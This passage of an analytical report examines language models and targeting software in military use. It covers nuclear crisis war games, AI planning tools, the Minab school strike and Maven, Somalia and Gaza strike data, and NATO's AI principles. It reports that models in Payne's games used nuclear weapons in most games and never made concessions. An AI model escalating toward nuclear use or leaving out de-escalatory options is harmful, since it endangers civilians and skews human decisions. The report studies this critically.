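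To compare two answers, a program turns each word into a list of numbers that depends on the words around it, then matches the word with the closest one in the other answer. The inconsistency score is one minus the resulting similarity, so it is 0 for identical texts and about 1 for unrelated ones. The researchers first tested the score on general-knowledge answers. It averaged 0.08 when they swapped in synonyms, 0.17 when they reordered the text and 0.37 when they changed its meaning. They treated a score of 0.25 or more as a sign that two answers differ in meaning, and all five models gave answers that differed by this standard.

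One pair of GPT-4 answers scored 0.73 on a measure of how much answers differ. One answer would send a damaged destroyer home for repairs and deploy no more troops for now. The other would spend 200 million dollars on automated defences for the task force and let crews use flares and sound cannons against Chinese militia boats. Both begin with diplomacy at the United Nations. The score doesn't measure error, and neither answer is obviously wrong. The study had no human comparison, and two experienced officers might disagree just as much.

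An officer who asks only once will not notice the inconsistency. Turning down the randomness of the model's word choice reduced the differences but did not remove them. The researchers then switched the randomness off and reworded the prompt in 20 ways that kept its meaning. The answers still differed about as much as with a low level of randomness, and more than paraphrases of one another would. A staff could ask a question several times in different words and treat disagreement as a warning. Agreement would be weaker evidence that the answer is sound, since a model can repeat the same mistake every time.

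### Nuclear crises with newer models

Payne's study is the most detailed test of more recent models. Payne, a scholar at King's College London, had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of two nuclear powers, loosely based on the United States and the Soviet Union around 1960. They played 21 games totaling 329 turns. On each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's next move, announced an intention and then chose an action, which could differ from the announcement. Each model chose without access to the other's choice for that turn.

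The list of actions had 30 steps, each with a description and a number. The models received only the descriptions. The numbers ranged from −95 for complete surrender to 1,000 for an all-out nuclear attack on cities, with 0 for a return to the starting positions and 450 for a limited nuclear strike on a military target.

In 20 of the 21 games, at least one side used nuclear weapons. The rates per model were lower, because a game counted toward the 20 even if only one side used them.

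| Share of each model's 14 games | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Used nuclear weapons (450 or above) | 86% | 79% | 64% |
| Reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack (850 or above) | 64% | 29% | 36% |
| Reached all-out nuclear war (1,000) | 0% | 7% | 14% |

The last row includes all-out wars that began by accident. At nuclear levels, the simulation sometimes replaced a model's choice with one that was one to three steps higher, and this happened in both of GPT-5.2's all-out wars. Only Gemini deliberately chose all-out war, and it did so once. Claude never did in its 14 games, but its true rate could still be as high as 19 per cent, by the method used earlier for trials without a failure.

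No model chose any of the eight steps below zero, which included small symbolic concessions and a ceasefire proposal. The mildest choice in the tournament was a return to the starting positions, which made up 6.9 per cent of actions.

GPT-5.2 used nuclear weapons more often and won more games when the scenario had a deadline. In six open-ended games it used them once, and it lost all four of those played against the other models. In eight games with a deadline of 12 to 20 turns, it used them every time and won six. A tester who had run only the open-ended games would have approved it as a restrained adviser. The defined use case for a crisis tool would therefore need to state whether the tool may advise under time pressure, and the tests would need to include time pressure.

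Forecasting an opponent's moves is closer to ordinary intelligence work than making nuclear choices is. Claude's predictions fell within 50 points of the opponent's actual move 66 per cent of the time, against 59 per cent for GPT-5.2 and 51 per cent for Gemini. These figures overstate accuracy at low levels of violence, where 50 points span several steps, from a diplomatic protest to border raids. The worst errors came late in the games. In one, Claude was close to victory on turn 11 of 12 and predicted that GPT-5.2 would stage a nuclear demonstration, but GPT-5.2 threatened to destroy cities and won. The opponents were also language models, so the figures do not measure how well any of the three would predict a human leader.

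### How much of the escalation comes from the game?

Critics of such studies point out that the scenarios invite escalation. Two of Payne's prompts give a model that follows instructions little reason for restraint. One warns that "Failure to act preemptively means certain destruction" and adds that success requires decisive nuclear action. The other tells the model that "all options must be considered" because the alternative is national annihilation.

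The scoring also rewards escalation. The side that chooses the higher step gains territory in proportion to the gap between the two choices, and a lead of five points ends the game. If one side launches a major conventional attack (80), the other gains more territory by responding with a limited strike (450, a gap of 370) than with a nuclear threat (350, a gap of 270). Threats against cities count as only 350 until someone has used a nuclear weapon. The victory conditions do not include civilian deaths. The models did not see the numbers, but they saw who had gained territory after each turn, and a player who makes concessions alone generally loses territory.

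Even Payne's accident rule only escalates actions, although real accidents can also weaken them, for instance when a missile fails to launch or an order arrives late. The LessWrong post *strategic nuclear war twice as likely to occur by accident* questions how Payne designed and interpreted the rule.

Still, the rules do not fully explain the models' behavior, because different models played the same scenario differently. In a test of alliance leadership, Claude and Gemini reached a threat of strategic nuclear attack within a 16-turn game. When GPT-5.2 played the same scenario against itself, the game ran for the full 40 turns and neither side did more than announce that it was considering nuclear weapons. The effect of deadlines is harder to isolate, as Payne acknowledges, because the games with deadlines also had different storylines from those without. However, GPT-5.2 also used nuclear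 weapons in a deadline game about a race for mineral deposits, which involved no threat to national survival.

In *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, League and Dawson (2026) report a different result from their own game, in which AI players led two nuclear-armed states with a long-standing border dispute. League and Dawson expected a war after reading the studies by Rivera's team and Payne. Over several turns, the players staged nuclear demonstrations but avoided war. League and Dawson then raised the stakes by giving one side new tactical nuclear weapons. They argue that nobody yet knows where the escalation comes from. One game can't overturn the results of 21 others, but it shows that nuclear crises between AI players do not always end in war.

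A cleaner way to test the effect of wording is to keep the scenario fixed and change one phrase. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) did this with multiple-choice questions in which two of the answers meant threatening or using nuclear weapons. Claude picked one of these in 9.6 per cent of its answers, and in 10.7 per cent when the researchers added phrases about an existential threat and a high payload, which is not a significant change. The same phrases raised DeepSeek's rate by about half, from 15.8 to 24.0 per cent, so the effect of wording can differ between models.

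These rates are far lower than Payne's 20 games in 21, but they are measured per decision rather than per game. A small rate per decision can produce a nuclear event in almost every game. For example, a two-player game of 15 turns contains 30 decisions. If each decision has an independent 10 per cent chance of being nuclear, the chance of at least one nuclear choice in the game is 1 − 0.9³⁰, or about 96 per cent.

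Users may also be able to reduce escalation. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) reports that adding two simple, non-technical interventions to an earlier study's war game substantially reduced escalation. This is encouraging for a headquarters that writes its prompts carefully, but it also confirms that the models' behaviour depends heavily on the set-up, which a hurried officer may change without noticing.

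Newer models clearly escalated in Payne's game, as earlier models had in the 2024 experiments, and the benchmark confirms that wording still matters for some of them. These results do not establish that models became more aggressive between 2024 and 2026, because the games differed. GPT-4 and Claude 2 launched no nuclear weapons in a game that often began without a crisis, while their successors launched them in a game that began with one and rewarded force. Separating the effect of the model from that of the game would require running old and new models through the same game. Newer versions have since replaced all three models Payne tested.

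### Plans in seconds

Military staff would more often ask a model for a plan than for a decision on nuclear war. *COA-GPT* (Goecks, 2024) describes a system from the US Army's research laboratory that drafts courses of action. The system gives a language model excerpts from military doctrine and the mission, as text and images. The model produces a first plan within seconds, and the commander can then comment, receive a revised version and approve it. The laboratory tested the plans in a militarised version of StarCraft II, a commercial strategy game, comparing them with those of a human expert and of programs that had learned by trial and error.

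The game allows a fair comparison because every plan faces the same enemy under the same rules, but it cannot show whether a real brigade could carry out the plan. A game engine moves units the moment it receives a command, while a brigade needs written orders, fuel, bridges that can bear its tanks and subordinates who understand what the commander wants. The model is from early 2024, and the laboratory that built the system also tested it. The system was compared with only one expert, which is little evidence of how a full staff would have done.

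The US Air Force has reported similar gains in speed from DASH, a series of experiments in which officers and software work on the same air-battle problems. The service said that in the second round, in 2025, the software produced recommendations in under ten seconds and offered 30 times as many options as teams without it. A general on the team behind the experiment said that year that the software's plans were not necessarily all viable. The team is also responsible for developing the Air Force's future battle-management system, and software companies took part with their own products. Both had reasons to want good results, so it matters who judged the plans and whether they knew which came from a machine.

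Fast drafting also gives staff more to check. If software writes 90 options where a human team would write three, checking them all at 15 minutes each takes 22.5 hours. Staff could check only the three plans the software ranks highest, but they would then depend on its ranking as well as its drafting. It would be more useful to measure how long staff take to reach a plan they have checked and are willing to issue, and how many serious faults independent planners later find in it.

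### From a game to a headquarters

Critics of the crisis games usually object that no staff would let a model decide. In Axios' *AI really likes using nuclear weapons in simulated war scenarios* (2026), Payne agrees that nobody is giving a chatbot "the keys to missile silos", but says armed forces already use models for decision support, where they shape the discussion among human strategists. Another article in War on the Rocks considers his study thoughtful and more careful about its limits than most of the headlines about it, but objects to the conclusion that such games prove AI will necessarily create dangerous new routes to escalation.

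How much could advice matter if people keep the decision? Suppose a staff on its own would choose an escalatory option in a share *h* of crises, and the model recommends one in a share *m*. When the two disagree, the staff switches to the model's view in a share *s* of cases. The staff's new rate of escalation is then

*h* + *s*(*m* − *h*).

If *h* is 10 per cent, *m* is 30 per cent and *s* is 25 per cent, the rate rises to 15 per cent. A staff that overrules the model three times out of four would still escalate 50 per cent more often than before. A model more restrained than the staff would lower the rate.

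The effect depends on *s*, and the evidence on that comes from other settings. In Horowitz and Kahn's aircraft-recognition experiment, people changed their answers in 23 per cent of the rounds in which they received advice. By contrast, *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (2026) reports that neither AI nor human advice changed what participants did, although they preferred the AI's. Participants discussed a decision about a charitable donation with a chatbot or another person, or received no advice, before making a choice with real incentives. People may be much less sure about an adversary's intentions than about their own views on charity. Neither experiment shows how far a commander would follow a model in a crisis.

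Software can also influence a commander's choice by leaving out an option, which the commander may then never consider. The models in Payne's games made no concessions in about 650 choices. If a planning tool behaved the same way, a staff could reject every bad plan and still miss the option it needed. A simple precaution would be to require at least one de-escalatory option in every set, written by an officer if the software does not supply one.

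A direct test would give many staffs the same crisis and randomly assign each one a restrained model, an escalatory model or none. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise from 10 to 15 per cent at the usual significance level, researchers would need roughly 680 teams in each group. Lamparth's study divided 214 experts into 48 teams.

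## What does the record of AI-supported targeting in war show?

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, two US Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. They killed more than 150 people, including at least 123 children, according to *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), a Bloomberg investigation carried by the Los Angeles Times. US Central Command (Centcom), which runs US operations in the Middle East, had prepared its targets with the Maven Smart System, the American counterpart of the platform NATO bought in 2025. The strike is probably the best-documented deadly targeting error involving such software, but most of the evidence about the software comes from anonymous officials.

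Counts of the dead in the Minab school strike range from 156 to at least 175. In March, Iranian authorities told the New York Times that at least 175 people had died, according to Human Rights Watch (2026). *Deadly Iran school strike casts shadow over Pentagon's AI targeting push* (Livingstone, 2026) cites UN and Iranian officials for a toll of at least 168. Later counts are lower. *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (DeCamp, 2026) reports that in early April the prosecutor in Minab listed 156 dead: 120 pupils, 26 teachers, the unborn child of one teacher, seven parents, a bus driver and a clinic technician. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026).

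The US government has not publicly accepted responsibility for the strike. In September the UN mission found reasonable grounds to conclude that the strike was a war crime, and wrote that the United States had "failed in its obligation to do everything feasible to verify" the target. A senior American official told Bloomberg that the country does not target civilians, which does not address whether it did enough to verify the target.

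### How the school stayed on the target list

The missiles hit what the staff had aimed at, but the record misidentified the school building. Satellite images showed precise hits on the school and at least six Revolutionary Guard buildings, according to a New York Times analysis republished by Pan-African News Wire (2026). Wes Bryant, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, called the strikes "picture perfect".

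The school building was once part of the neighbouring Revolutionary Guard navy base. Just Security, a law and policy journal, dates the separation to between 2013 and 2016. Commercial satellite images show that the walls and separate entrances were complete by 2017, and an image from 2018 shows painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings. In 2026 the American target database still listed the site as a Revolutionary Guard facility.

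An American intelligence analyst noticed the changes in 2019 and recorded them in a digital tool that had no link to the target database. The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, a summary of an earlier Los Angeles Times report, reports that this database, MIDB, dates from the 1980s and still depends heavily on manual entry. Its automated replacement is years behind schedule. Staff reviewed the building several times, but nobody corrected the entry. A better image detector would not have fixed this part of the failure, because a person had already spotted the changes.

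Old imagery doesn't fully explain the error either. The New York Times reported that the images used were seven years old, which would date them to about 2019. If so, they should already have shown the walls and probably the playground. Either nobody looked at them closely, or whoever examined them interpreted them in light of the military label.

Commanders may also have known that the problem went beyond one building. In July, CNN's sources said that senior officers had been warned about outdated intelligence behind the target list and had bypassed the warnings for the sake of "expediency", according to Common Dreams. The New York Times (2026) had reported in March that investigators still did not know why the staff used old information or who had failed to verify it.

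### A thousand targets in a day

US forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours. Staffs used to need hours to list proposed targets and check them against an operation's aims. With Maven, much of that work took several minutes, according to people involved in the Pentagon's inquiry. Defense One (2026) reports that Adm. Brad Cooper, who commands Centcom, said AI could do hours or days of work in seconds.

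The expected number of wrong strikes depends on both the size of the list and the quality of the review:

wrong strikes = targets × share of records that are wrong × share of wrong records that reviewers miss.

Suppose 1 per cent of 1,000 target records, or 10, are out of date. If reviewers miss one of the 10, it leads to one wrong strike. If they rush and miss four, the same database leads to four wrong strikes. A slower campaign with 100 targets a day and the more careful review would produce one wrong strike every ten days.

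Several checks could have caught the Minab entry. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, describes how the US military normally handles a "deliberate target", a fixed site selected in advance. Centcom has built up a list of targets over decades, and military lawyers scrutinise it. Reviewers look at the targets again in the last 24 to 48 hours before a strike. If something seems odd, they can have computer-vision software compare old and new satellite images. That comparison could well have revealed the new walls, but somebody had to become suspicious first. It is unclear whether anyone asked for it.

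Target vetting is an optional check of whether the intelligence behind a target is accurate. A former senior intelligence official told the Los Angeles Times that it would be unthinkable for a commander to skip it on the first day of a campaign. It is also unclear whether Centcom did this vetting.

Civilian-harm specialists had routinely provided another check. They help draw up "no strike" lists that include schools, tell planners how many civilians live near a target, and suggest smaller weapons, according to Michigan Public (2026). The Pentagon built up these teams after a drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians in August 2021. Under Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth, it cut staff across several of them by about 90 per cent, to fewer than 20 people, and Centcom's team went from ten members to one. No specialist reviewed the Minab site. Officials told Bloomberg this was partly because of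 the cuts and partly because of a decision to leave the team out of planning. A review would have mapped the civilian surroundings, so it would have had a fair chance of finding a school that operated openly.

### What part did Maven play?

Officials involved in the Pentagon's inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom personnel relied too much on the AI in Maven. Some expected the system to flag old or inconsistent intelligence, though the officials could not explain why. If this expectation was widespread, staff may have taken the lack of a warning as evidence that a record was sound, which would resemble an error of omission.

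A Palantir spokesperson said the company is not responsible for the data in Maven or for spotting flaws in the intelligence, and that nothing shows its software caused the error. Two people familiar with its contracts agreed that the government has primary responsibility for the data. They added that users of such tools often develop an understanding that differs from the contract.

Maven may have been unsafe in use even if Palantir is right about the contract. Nobody has published evidence that the system failed to meet its specification, but the mismatch in expectations counts against it on validation. Testers might have exposed the mismatch before the war by planting outdated records in a trial and watching what the staff did. After the strike, Palantir added a function that re-examines the intelligence behind a target and flags inconsistencies, according to a person familiar with the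 work. That person said the function had already caught some anomalies but gave no figures for missed errors or false alarms.

Former officials who spoke to Albergotti in March blamed intelligence staff, who they said failed to recognise changes in satellite images and either missed public information about the school or failed to add it to the database. Albergotti argues that AI would probably not have made this mistake, since an internet search could have found the school and Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it on the full target list. Software that compares old and new images would also flag new sheds and car parks at hundreds of other sites, and staff would need time to sort through the alerts.

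This account came out six months before Bloomberg's, so the former officials were not responding to the reported findings about over-reliance. The two accounts are compatible, because analysts left the wrong label in the database and planners may then have trusted Maven to catch such labels. Jack Shanahan, the first director of Project Maven, told the Los Angeles Times that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He also warned Albergotti that officers could come to rely too much on machine outputs and cut short their own review.

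The claims about AI's part have very different support:

| Claim | Evidence |
|---|---|
| The database listed a school as a military site | Officials in the inquiry; satellite images confirm the change of use |
| Staff entered the site into Maven with other potential targets | Unnamed officials in the inquiry |
| Some staff relied too much on Maven | Unnamed officials in the inquiry; no published records |
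| An AI model chose the school or ranked it highly | Inference; no published evidence |
| The strike would not have happened without Maven | Inference; no published evidence |

Some press accounts go further than their source. EconoTimes says Bloomberg reported that Maven recommended the school as a target. The Los Angeles Times version says, more cautiously, that staff fed the site into Maven and that the site "ultimately emerged" as one of the recommended targets for the first day. That leaves open whether a model or a hand-written rule raised the site's priority, or officers picked it from a list. The Decoder summarises reports that Anthropic's language model Claude worked inside Maven and suggested roughly 1,000 targets on the first day. But Albergotti writes that the military uses AI mostly to find unknown or moving targets, and that the Minab compound had probably been on a list for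 years. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* concludes that no published account shows an AI system choosing on its own to attack the school. Gen. David Petraeus, a former head of Centcom, said in October that he believed a human had made the final decision.

Defense One concluded more broadly that the strike indicates Maven lets targeting move faster than people can validate it. The reported findings fit that view, but the wrong entry had already gone uncorrected for years when the work was much slower, so speed cannot be the only cause.

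The finding of over-reliance can also look firmer than it is because several outlets repeat it. The New Indian Express and The Straits Times' *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms* both repeat Bloomberg's reporting. Outlook India credits the Washington Post but reports the same findings and the same Palantir statement. These articles add little or no independent evidence. The Pentagon's report could resolve much of the uncertainty. Officials said in September that it had been nearly complete for months, and in October advisers to Hegseth planned to hold it until after the November midterm elections at the earliest. A House bill would require the Pentagon to send the report to the Armed Services Committee within 30 days of completion, but that deadline would not start while the Pentagon described the inquiry as ongoing.

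### Earlier strikes in Syria and Iraq

American forces had used Maven's image recognition for years before the Iran war. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi near Barisha in Syria. *Maven's dawn*, an analysis for the monitoring group Airwars (Shabibi, 2026), reports that the software detected a nearby vehicle that human observers had missed, and that the ground commander called in an attack on it. Helicopters killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, Barakat, who told the American broadcaster NPR that they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim and never released the results of a second review.

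If Barakat's account is true, the detector still correctly found a vehicle, but it could not show the commander who was inside. A test of vehicle detection would have counted this as a success, and better accuracy on that test would not have helped the three men.

In February 2024, US forces struck more than 85 targets in Iraq and Syria. Centcom's chief technology officer told Bloomberg that computer vision had helped identify where there might be threats. Airwars describes this as the first such public statement about individual American strikes. One of the dead was Abdul-Rahman al-Rawi, a 20-year-old student in the Iraqi town of al-Qaim. The military acknowledged that a strike had probably killed him and sent his family a letter of condolence. Press.lv's *Проект Maven* reports that the military later said it could not tell whether AI had been used in that strike. Without a record of which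 targets came from the software, even the military may be unable to compare strikes with AI support to strikes without it.

### Somalia before and after Maven

Shabibi looked for a pattern across many strikes. According to Katrina Manson's book on Project Maven, the software reached Baledogle airbase in Somalia in December 2017. Airwars was already compiling reports of American strikes there, so Shabibi could compare the two years before that date with the two years after. Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026) summarises the figures.

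| | Two years before | Two years after |
|---|---|---|
| Alleged US strikes | 64 | 153 |
| Civilians killed (minimum) | 25 | 79 |
| Civilians killed per strike | 0.39 | 0.52 |
| Strikes with reported civilian deaths or injuries | About 1 in 7 | More than 1 in 5 |

Civilian deaths roughly tripled, mostly because there were more strikes. At the earlier rate of 0.39 deaths per strike, 153 strikes would have killed about 60 civilians. The additional strikes therefore account for about 35 of the 54 extra deaths, and the higher rate per strike accounts for the other 19.

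The rise in the share of strikes that harmed civilians could be chance. With so few strikes, a difference at least this large would appear about one time in four if the true share had stayed the same and each strike were independent. The risk may still have risen, but the sample is too small to show a change of this size.

Any of several other changes made at about the same time could have raised civilian deaths without Maven. In March 2017, the Trump administration declared part of Somalia an "area of active hostilities", which loosened the rules for strikes. Before then, commanders had needed near certainty that the target was present and that no civilians would be harmed. The administration also let lower-ranking officers approve strikes, and the military used more private contractors. The looser rules took effect about nine months before the software arrived, so the "before" period covers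 time under both sets of rules.

Strike counts from later years also suggest that policy influenced the number of strikes. There were 219 during Trump's first term and 51 in the four years under Biden, according to Task & Purpose, which cites Airwars. If commanders could still use Maven for Somalia under Biden, having it did not force the number up. Software that finds targets faster can still make a larger campaign easier for a government that wants one, and Shabibi notes that the rise in strikes fits Maven's goals.

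The death counts are uncertain too. US Africa Command acknowledged only two civilian casualties from more than a decade of strikes and raids in Somalia, The Intercept (2020) reported. Airwars' *US Forces in Somalia* estimates 91 to 167 civilian deaths for the whole campaign since 2007, counting strikes that the US declared or probably carried out. The two minimums in the table total 104 for four years alone, so the analysis seems to use a broader definition of an American strike or newer records.

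*When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, the version that The Intercept published with Airwars, claims only that there is no evidence that Maven reduced harm or made targeting more accurate. The figures support that claim, but they don't show that Maven increased harm, and they don't rule out that deaths would have risen further without it. A Palantir spokesperson told Airwars and The Intercept that the technology is critical to "the protection of civilians in the case of war", but the reported reply contains no data to support this.

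### Lavender and the Gospel in Gaza

Israel's campaign in Gaza after the Hamas attack of October 2023 is the best-known case outside the American military. The Israeli journalist Yuval Abraham described two targeting systems in +972 Magazine. *'A mass assassination factory'* (2023) describes the Gospel, which recommends buildings and other structures to attack, and *'Lavender'* (2024) describes a system of that name, which lists people.

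The Israeli military has publicly confirmed that it uses the Gospel to produce targets quickly. Aviv Kochavi, its chief of staff until January 2023, said that a target-producing machine generated 100 new targets a day during the 2021 war in Gaza, where staff had previously produced about 50 a year. That is about 730 times the earlier rate. Kochavi gave no figure for how many of the targets were correct.

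Abraham based his account of Lavender on interviews with six unnamed Israeli intelligence officers. They said the system scored most of Gaza's residents from 1 to 100 by how closely they resembled known militants, and that at one point it had marked as many as 37,000 people. Intelligence staff checked a random sample of several hundred of these by hand and found that about 90 per cent were linked to Hamas. About two weeks into the war, the army then let officers use the lists without examining the raw intelligence behind each name.

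Here, 90 per cent is the share of marked people who were correctly marked, so the sharp drop in the earlier launcher example does not apply. Still, if the sample represented the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people had no such link. With a sample of 300, sampling error alone could put that number anywhere from about 2,600 to 5,100. The 90 per cent figure would also no longer apply if an officer lowered the threshold to get more names.

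A more basic problem is that the sample may not have measured whether people were lawful targets. One source told Abraham that the training data used a loose definition of "Hamas operative" that included civil defence workers. If the people who checked the sample used the same definition, they would have counted a civil defence worker as a correct identification. A link to Hamas also does not by itself make someone a lawful target.

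Officers reported spending about 20 seconds on each name before they authorised a bombing, mostly to confirm that the person was a man. At that pace, one officer could approve all 37,000 names in about 26 eight-hour shifts. The check would catch a woman carrying a militant's phone, but not a man who had the same name as a militant or had been given a militant's old phone. Abraham's sources described men being misidentified in both of these ways.

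The Israeli military rejected much of this. It said that it does not use an AI system that identifies terrorist operatives or predicts whether a person is one. It described the system as a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources and said that analysts must independently verify that each target meets the legal definition. This reply is hard to reconcile with a lecture in early 2023, in which the head of an AI centre in Israeli military intelligence described a tool that starts from known Hamas members, ranks people who resemble them and applies a threshold. He, too, stressed that intelligence officers made the decisions. The main factual dispute is therefore about how thoroughly officers checked the system's output, and no outside body has had the logs needed to resolve it.

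The system's errors could explain only part of the killing. Abraham's sources said that commanders at times accepted up to 15 or 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant, and that the military often attacked these men at home. Under those rules, a strike on a correctly identified militant could still kill his family and neighbours. The military replied that it assesses each strike individually and does not attack when it expects excessive civilian harm.

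### What the missing records leave open

A force considering such software most needs to know whether the same staff, under the same rules, would harm fewer civilians with it or without it. To find out, researchers would need to know which strikes used the software, what it recommended, what reviewers changed and whom each strike killed. Airwars can estimate the deaths independently, but the Pentagon rarely discloses which strikes used AI, and Israel has not published such records.

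Researchers would also need a comparison group. For Somalia, they could compare the change there with the change in a similar conflict where the rules loosened but Maven did not arrive. Iraq and Syria are poor candidates because, by Manson's account, Maven reached them in the same month it reached Somalia. For the Iran war, there may be no comparison group. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026), a commentary in Foreign Policy In Focus, claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 American strikes, which, if true, leaves hardly any for comparison. Earlier wars are also poor comparisons because the Pentagon had larger civilian-harm teams for some of them and different rules for others.

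Even with complete records, researchers would struggle to show that software prevents rare disasters. Suppose one strike in 1,000 leads to a disaster like the one at Minab, and good software would halve that rate. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement, researchers would need about 47,000 strikes with the software and 47,000 without it, far more than were reported in the whole campaign. Changes in how often strikes cause any harm to civilians are easier to detect because such harm is much more common. Distinguishing a rate of 14 per cent from one of 20 per cent, roughly the Somali figures, would take about 600 strikes in each group.

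Nobody outside these forces can yet tell whether Maven, the Gospel or Lavender raised or lowered the number of civilians killed per strike, and the al-Qaim case suggests that the forces may not know either. Nobody can tell how often such systems prevented a mistake, because when an officer cancels a strike after a correct warning, there are no deaths for an outside monitor to count.

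## Where does NATO say machine learning should not be used, or not yet?

NATO has published no list of tasks that forces should keep machine learning out of, either permanently or until they know more, for example about whether targeting software increases or reduces civilian deaths. Its members agreed to six Principles of Responsible Use in 2021 and a revised AI strategy in 2024. Both set conditions for using AI without forbidding any particular use. For one targeting project, NATO has also said that people will keep authority over decisions to attack a particular target. Some NATO-affiliated military centres recommend stricter limits, but their recommendations aren't binding.

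### What the six principles exclude

NATO's AI principles are part of its 2021 AI strategy, which it published as a summary. NATO and its members committed to the principles, which apply to every type of AI application throughout its life. The principles set conditions for using AI but do not list tasks for which it is excluded, so the exclusions described here are inferences from the wording.

Under the principle of lawfulness, NATO and its members develop and use AI in accordance with national and international law. This rules out, for example, a tool that lists people as targets when it is in doubt whether they are civilians. The principle adds little here for states bound by Additional Protocol I, which already forbids attacking such people, and NATO notes that its principles do not change existing obligations. The principle also includes the words "as applicable", and the United States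 has not joined the Protocol, so two allies could reach different conclusions about the same tool on the same network.

The principle of responsibility and accountability calls for "clear human responsibility" and appropriate levels of judgement and care. A headquarters therefore couldn't let software issue orders for which no officer is responsible. But the principle doesn't guarantee officers the time or information to judge the software's recommendations, so a headquarters could make one officer responsible for 200 recommendations a day even if that officer had time to check only 40. The phrase "meaningful human control" does not appear in the published version of either strategy.

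NATO's principle of explainability and traceability requires AI to be "appropriately understandable and transparent". After the 2024 strike in al-Qaim, the US military could not tell whether it had used AI. A NATO headquarters with records that poor would breach the principle on any reasonable reading. However, review methods and procedures count as ways to make AI understandable, so the principle does not rule out neural networks whose inner workings nobody can interpret. *Responsible AI and data exploitation at NATO* (Nguyen, 2024), a presentation by an adviser at NATO headquarters, still listed "black box" technology among the main challenges.

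Chochtoulas and colleagues explain in their handbook for commanders that access to a model's code is not enough, because no legal adviser could trace how a model with billions of parameters reached a recommendation. If a tool rates a route as dangerous, they want it to show its reasons, such as recent incidents nearby or a resemblance to earlier ambushes. These reasons help an officer challenge the rating provided they are the ones that produced it, but a language model can write a convincing reason for almost any answer.

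Reliability is the most restrictive of the six principles. It requires "explicit, well-defined use cases" and testing within those use cases throughout an application's life. This excludes giving a staff a general-purpose language model and leaving them to work out its uses. Testing every use can also take many trials. A platform with 50 applications and a choice of four models in each would have 200 combinations to test. Running 300 trials of a combination without a failure would rule out a failure rate above about 1 per cent, so testing all 200 to that standard would take 60,000 trials.

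The principle's wording leaves two large gaps. It doesn't specify how narrow a use case must be, so a project team could write "supporting operational planning", which is far too broad to test. It also requires that applications be "subject to testing and assurance" but sets no minimum score they must reach, and the certification standard that the Review Board began to develop in 2023 does not seem to be public.

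NATO's principle of governability restricts AI to its intended functions, so staff may not use a planner built for fuel deliveries to choose targets. NATO and its members must also be able to detect unintended consequences and to disengage or switch off a system that doesn't work as intended. Arguably this excludes any tool that a headquarters can't work without, and a headquarters could become that dependent if 20 operators using the tool replaced 2,000 specialists. Switching a system off also doesn't help when the commander has already acted on a false summary.

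Under the last principle, bias mitigation, NATO and its members take proactive steps to minimise unintended bias. The 2021 strategy mentions bias against people for traits such as gender or ethnicity, but military software can have other biases. Chochtoulas and colleagues describe a tool that recommends how to defend a base and gives heavy weight to where past incidents occurred. If those records reflect where soldiers used to file reports, the tool will keep recommending guards there after the threat has moved. The principle rules out deploying such a tool without trying to find the bias, but it does not specify how much bias may remain.

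Three of the six principles contain the word "appropriate" or "appropriately". Some vagueness is reasonable, because a supply forecast needs less scrutiny than a target list, and because allies with different laws all had to accept the wording. NATO committed to "appropriate risk and/or impact assessments" before it deploys AI. No such assessment of MSS NATO seems to be public, so outsiders cannot see how strictly NATO interpreted "appropriate" for its own headquarters.

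### The 2024 revision

NATO revised the strategy in July 2024, after powerful language models had become widely available. The revision kept the six principles and added no forbidden uses. NATO called it vital to use generative AI, where applicable, "as soon as possible". It also described the safety concerns as significant, particularly for military use. Its response was to influence international norms and standards, and it did not hold back any application.

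The revision distinguishes narrow AI, designed for specific tasks, from frontier models, which can do many complex tasks, and acknowledges that their risks differ. But it sets no separate conditions for frontier models, an odd omission because they are the hardest to fit into a well-defined use case.

Two passages in the revised strategy could still delay a system. The first calls good data a prerequisite for secure and reliable AI, so a launcher detector whose training data contain no snow shouldn't go into service for a winter campaign. The second calls for allied test facilities that can determine whether an application is safe to use. Breaking Defense's *NATO updates AI strategy for the age of ChatGPT* (2024) points out that the 2021 strategy said only that test centres "could support" NATO's plans, whereas the 2024 one commits NATO to using them. This makes testing more likely, but the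 strategy doesn't instruct commanders to wait for the results.

NATO's later documents put more weight on speed. In January 2026, NATO said its digital strategy sought the "rapid integration" of tools for collaboration between people and machines. In July, it repeated a commitment from its 2025 summit to find, test and adopt new technological products, generally within 24 months. Two years is enough to test an image detector thoroughly, but a planning tool that ran one full planning cycle a day would complete only about 730 trials in that time. Even if every trial succeeded, they would only rule out failure rates above roughly 0.4 per cent.

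### Human authority in Next Generation Targeting

The closest NATO has come to publicly ruling out a use of AI in command software is its statement about Next Generation Targeting. NATO said humans would keep authority over engagement decisions, while AI would sift data and suggest options, according to IBTimes UK. The project, run by Allied Command Transformation (ACT), aims to connect members' national systems so that staffs can find, rank and assign targets faster. ACT tried it in Latvia at the end of October 2026 at NATO FUSE, an event with more than 30 countries and more than 100 companies.

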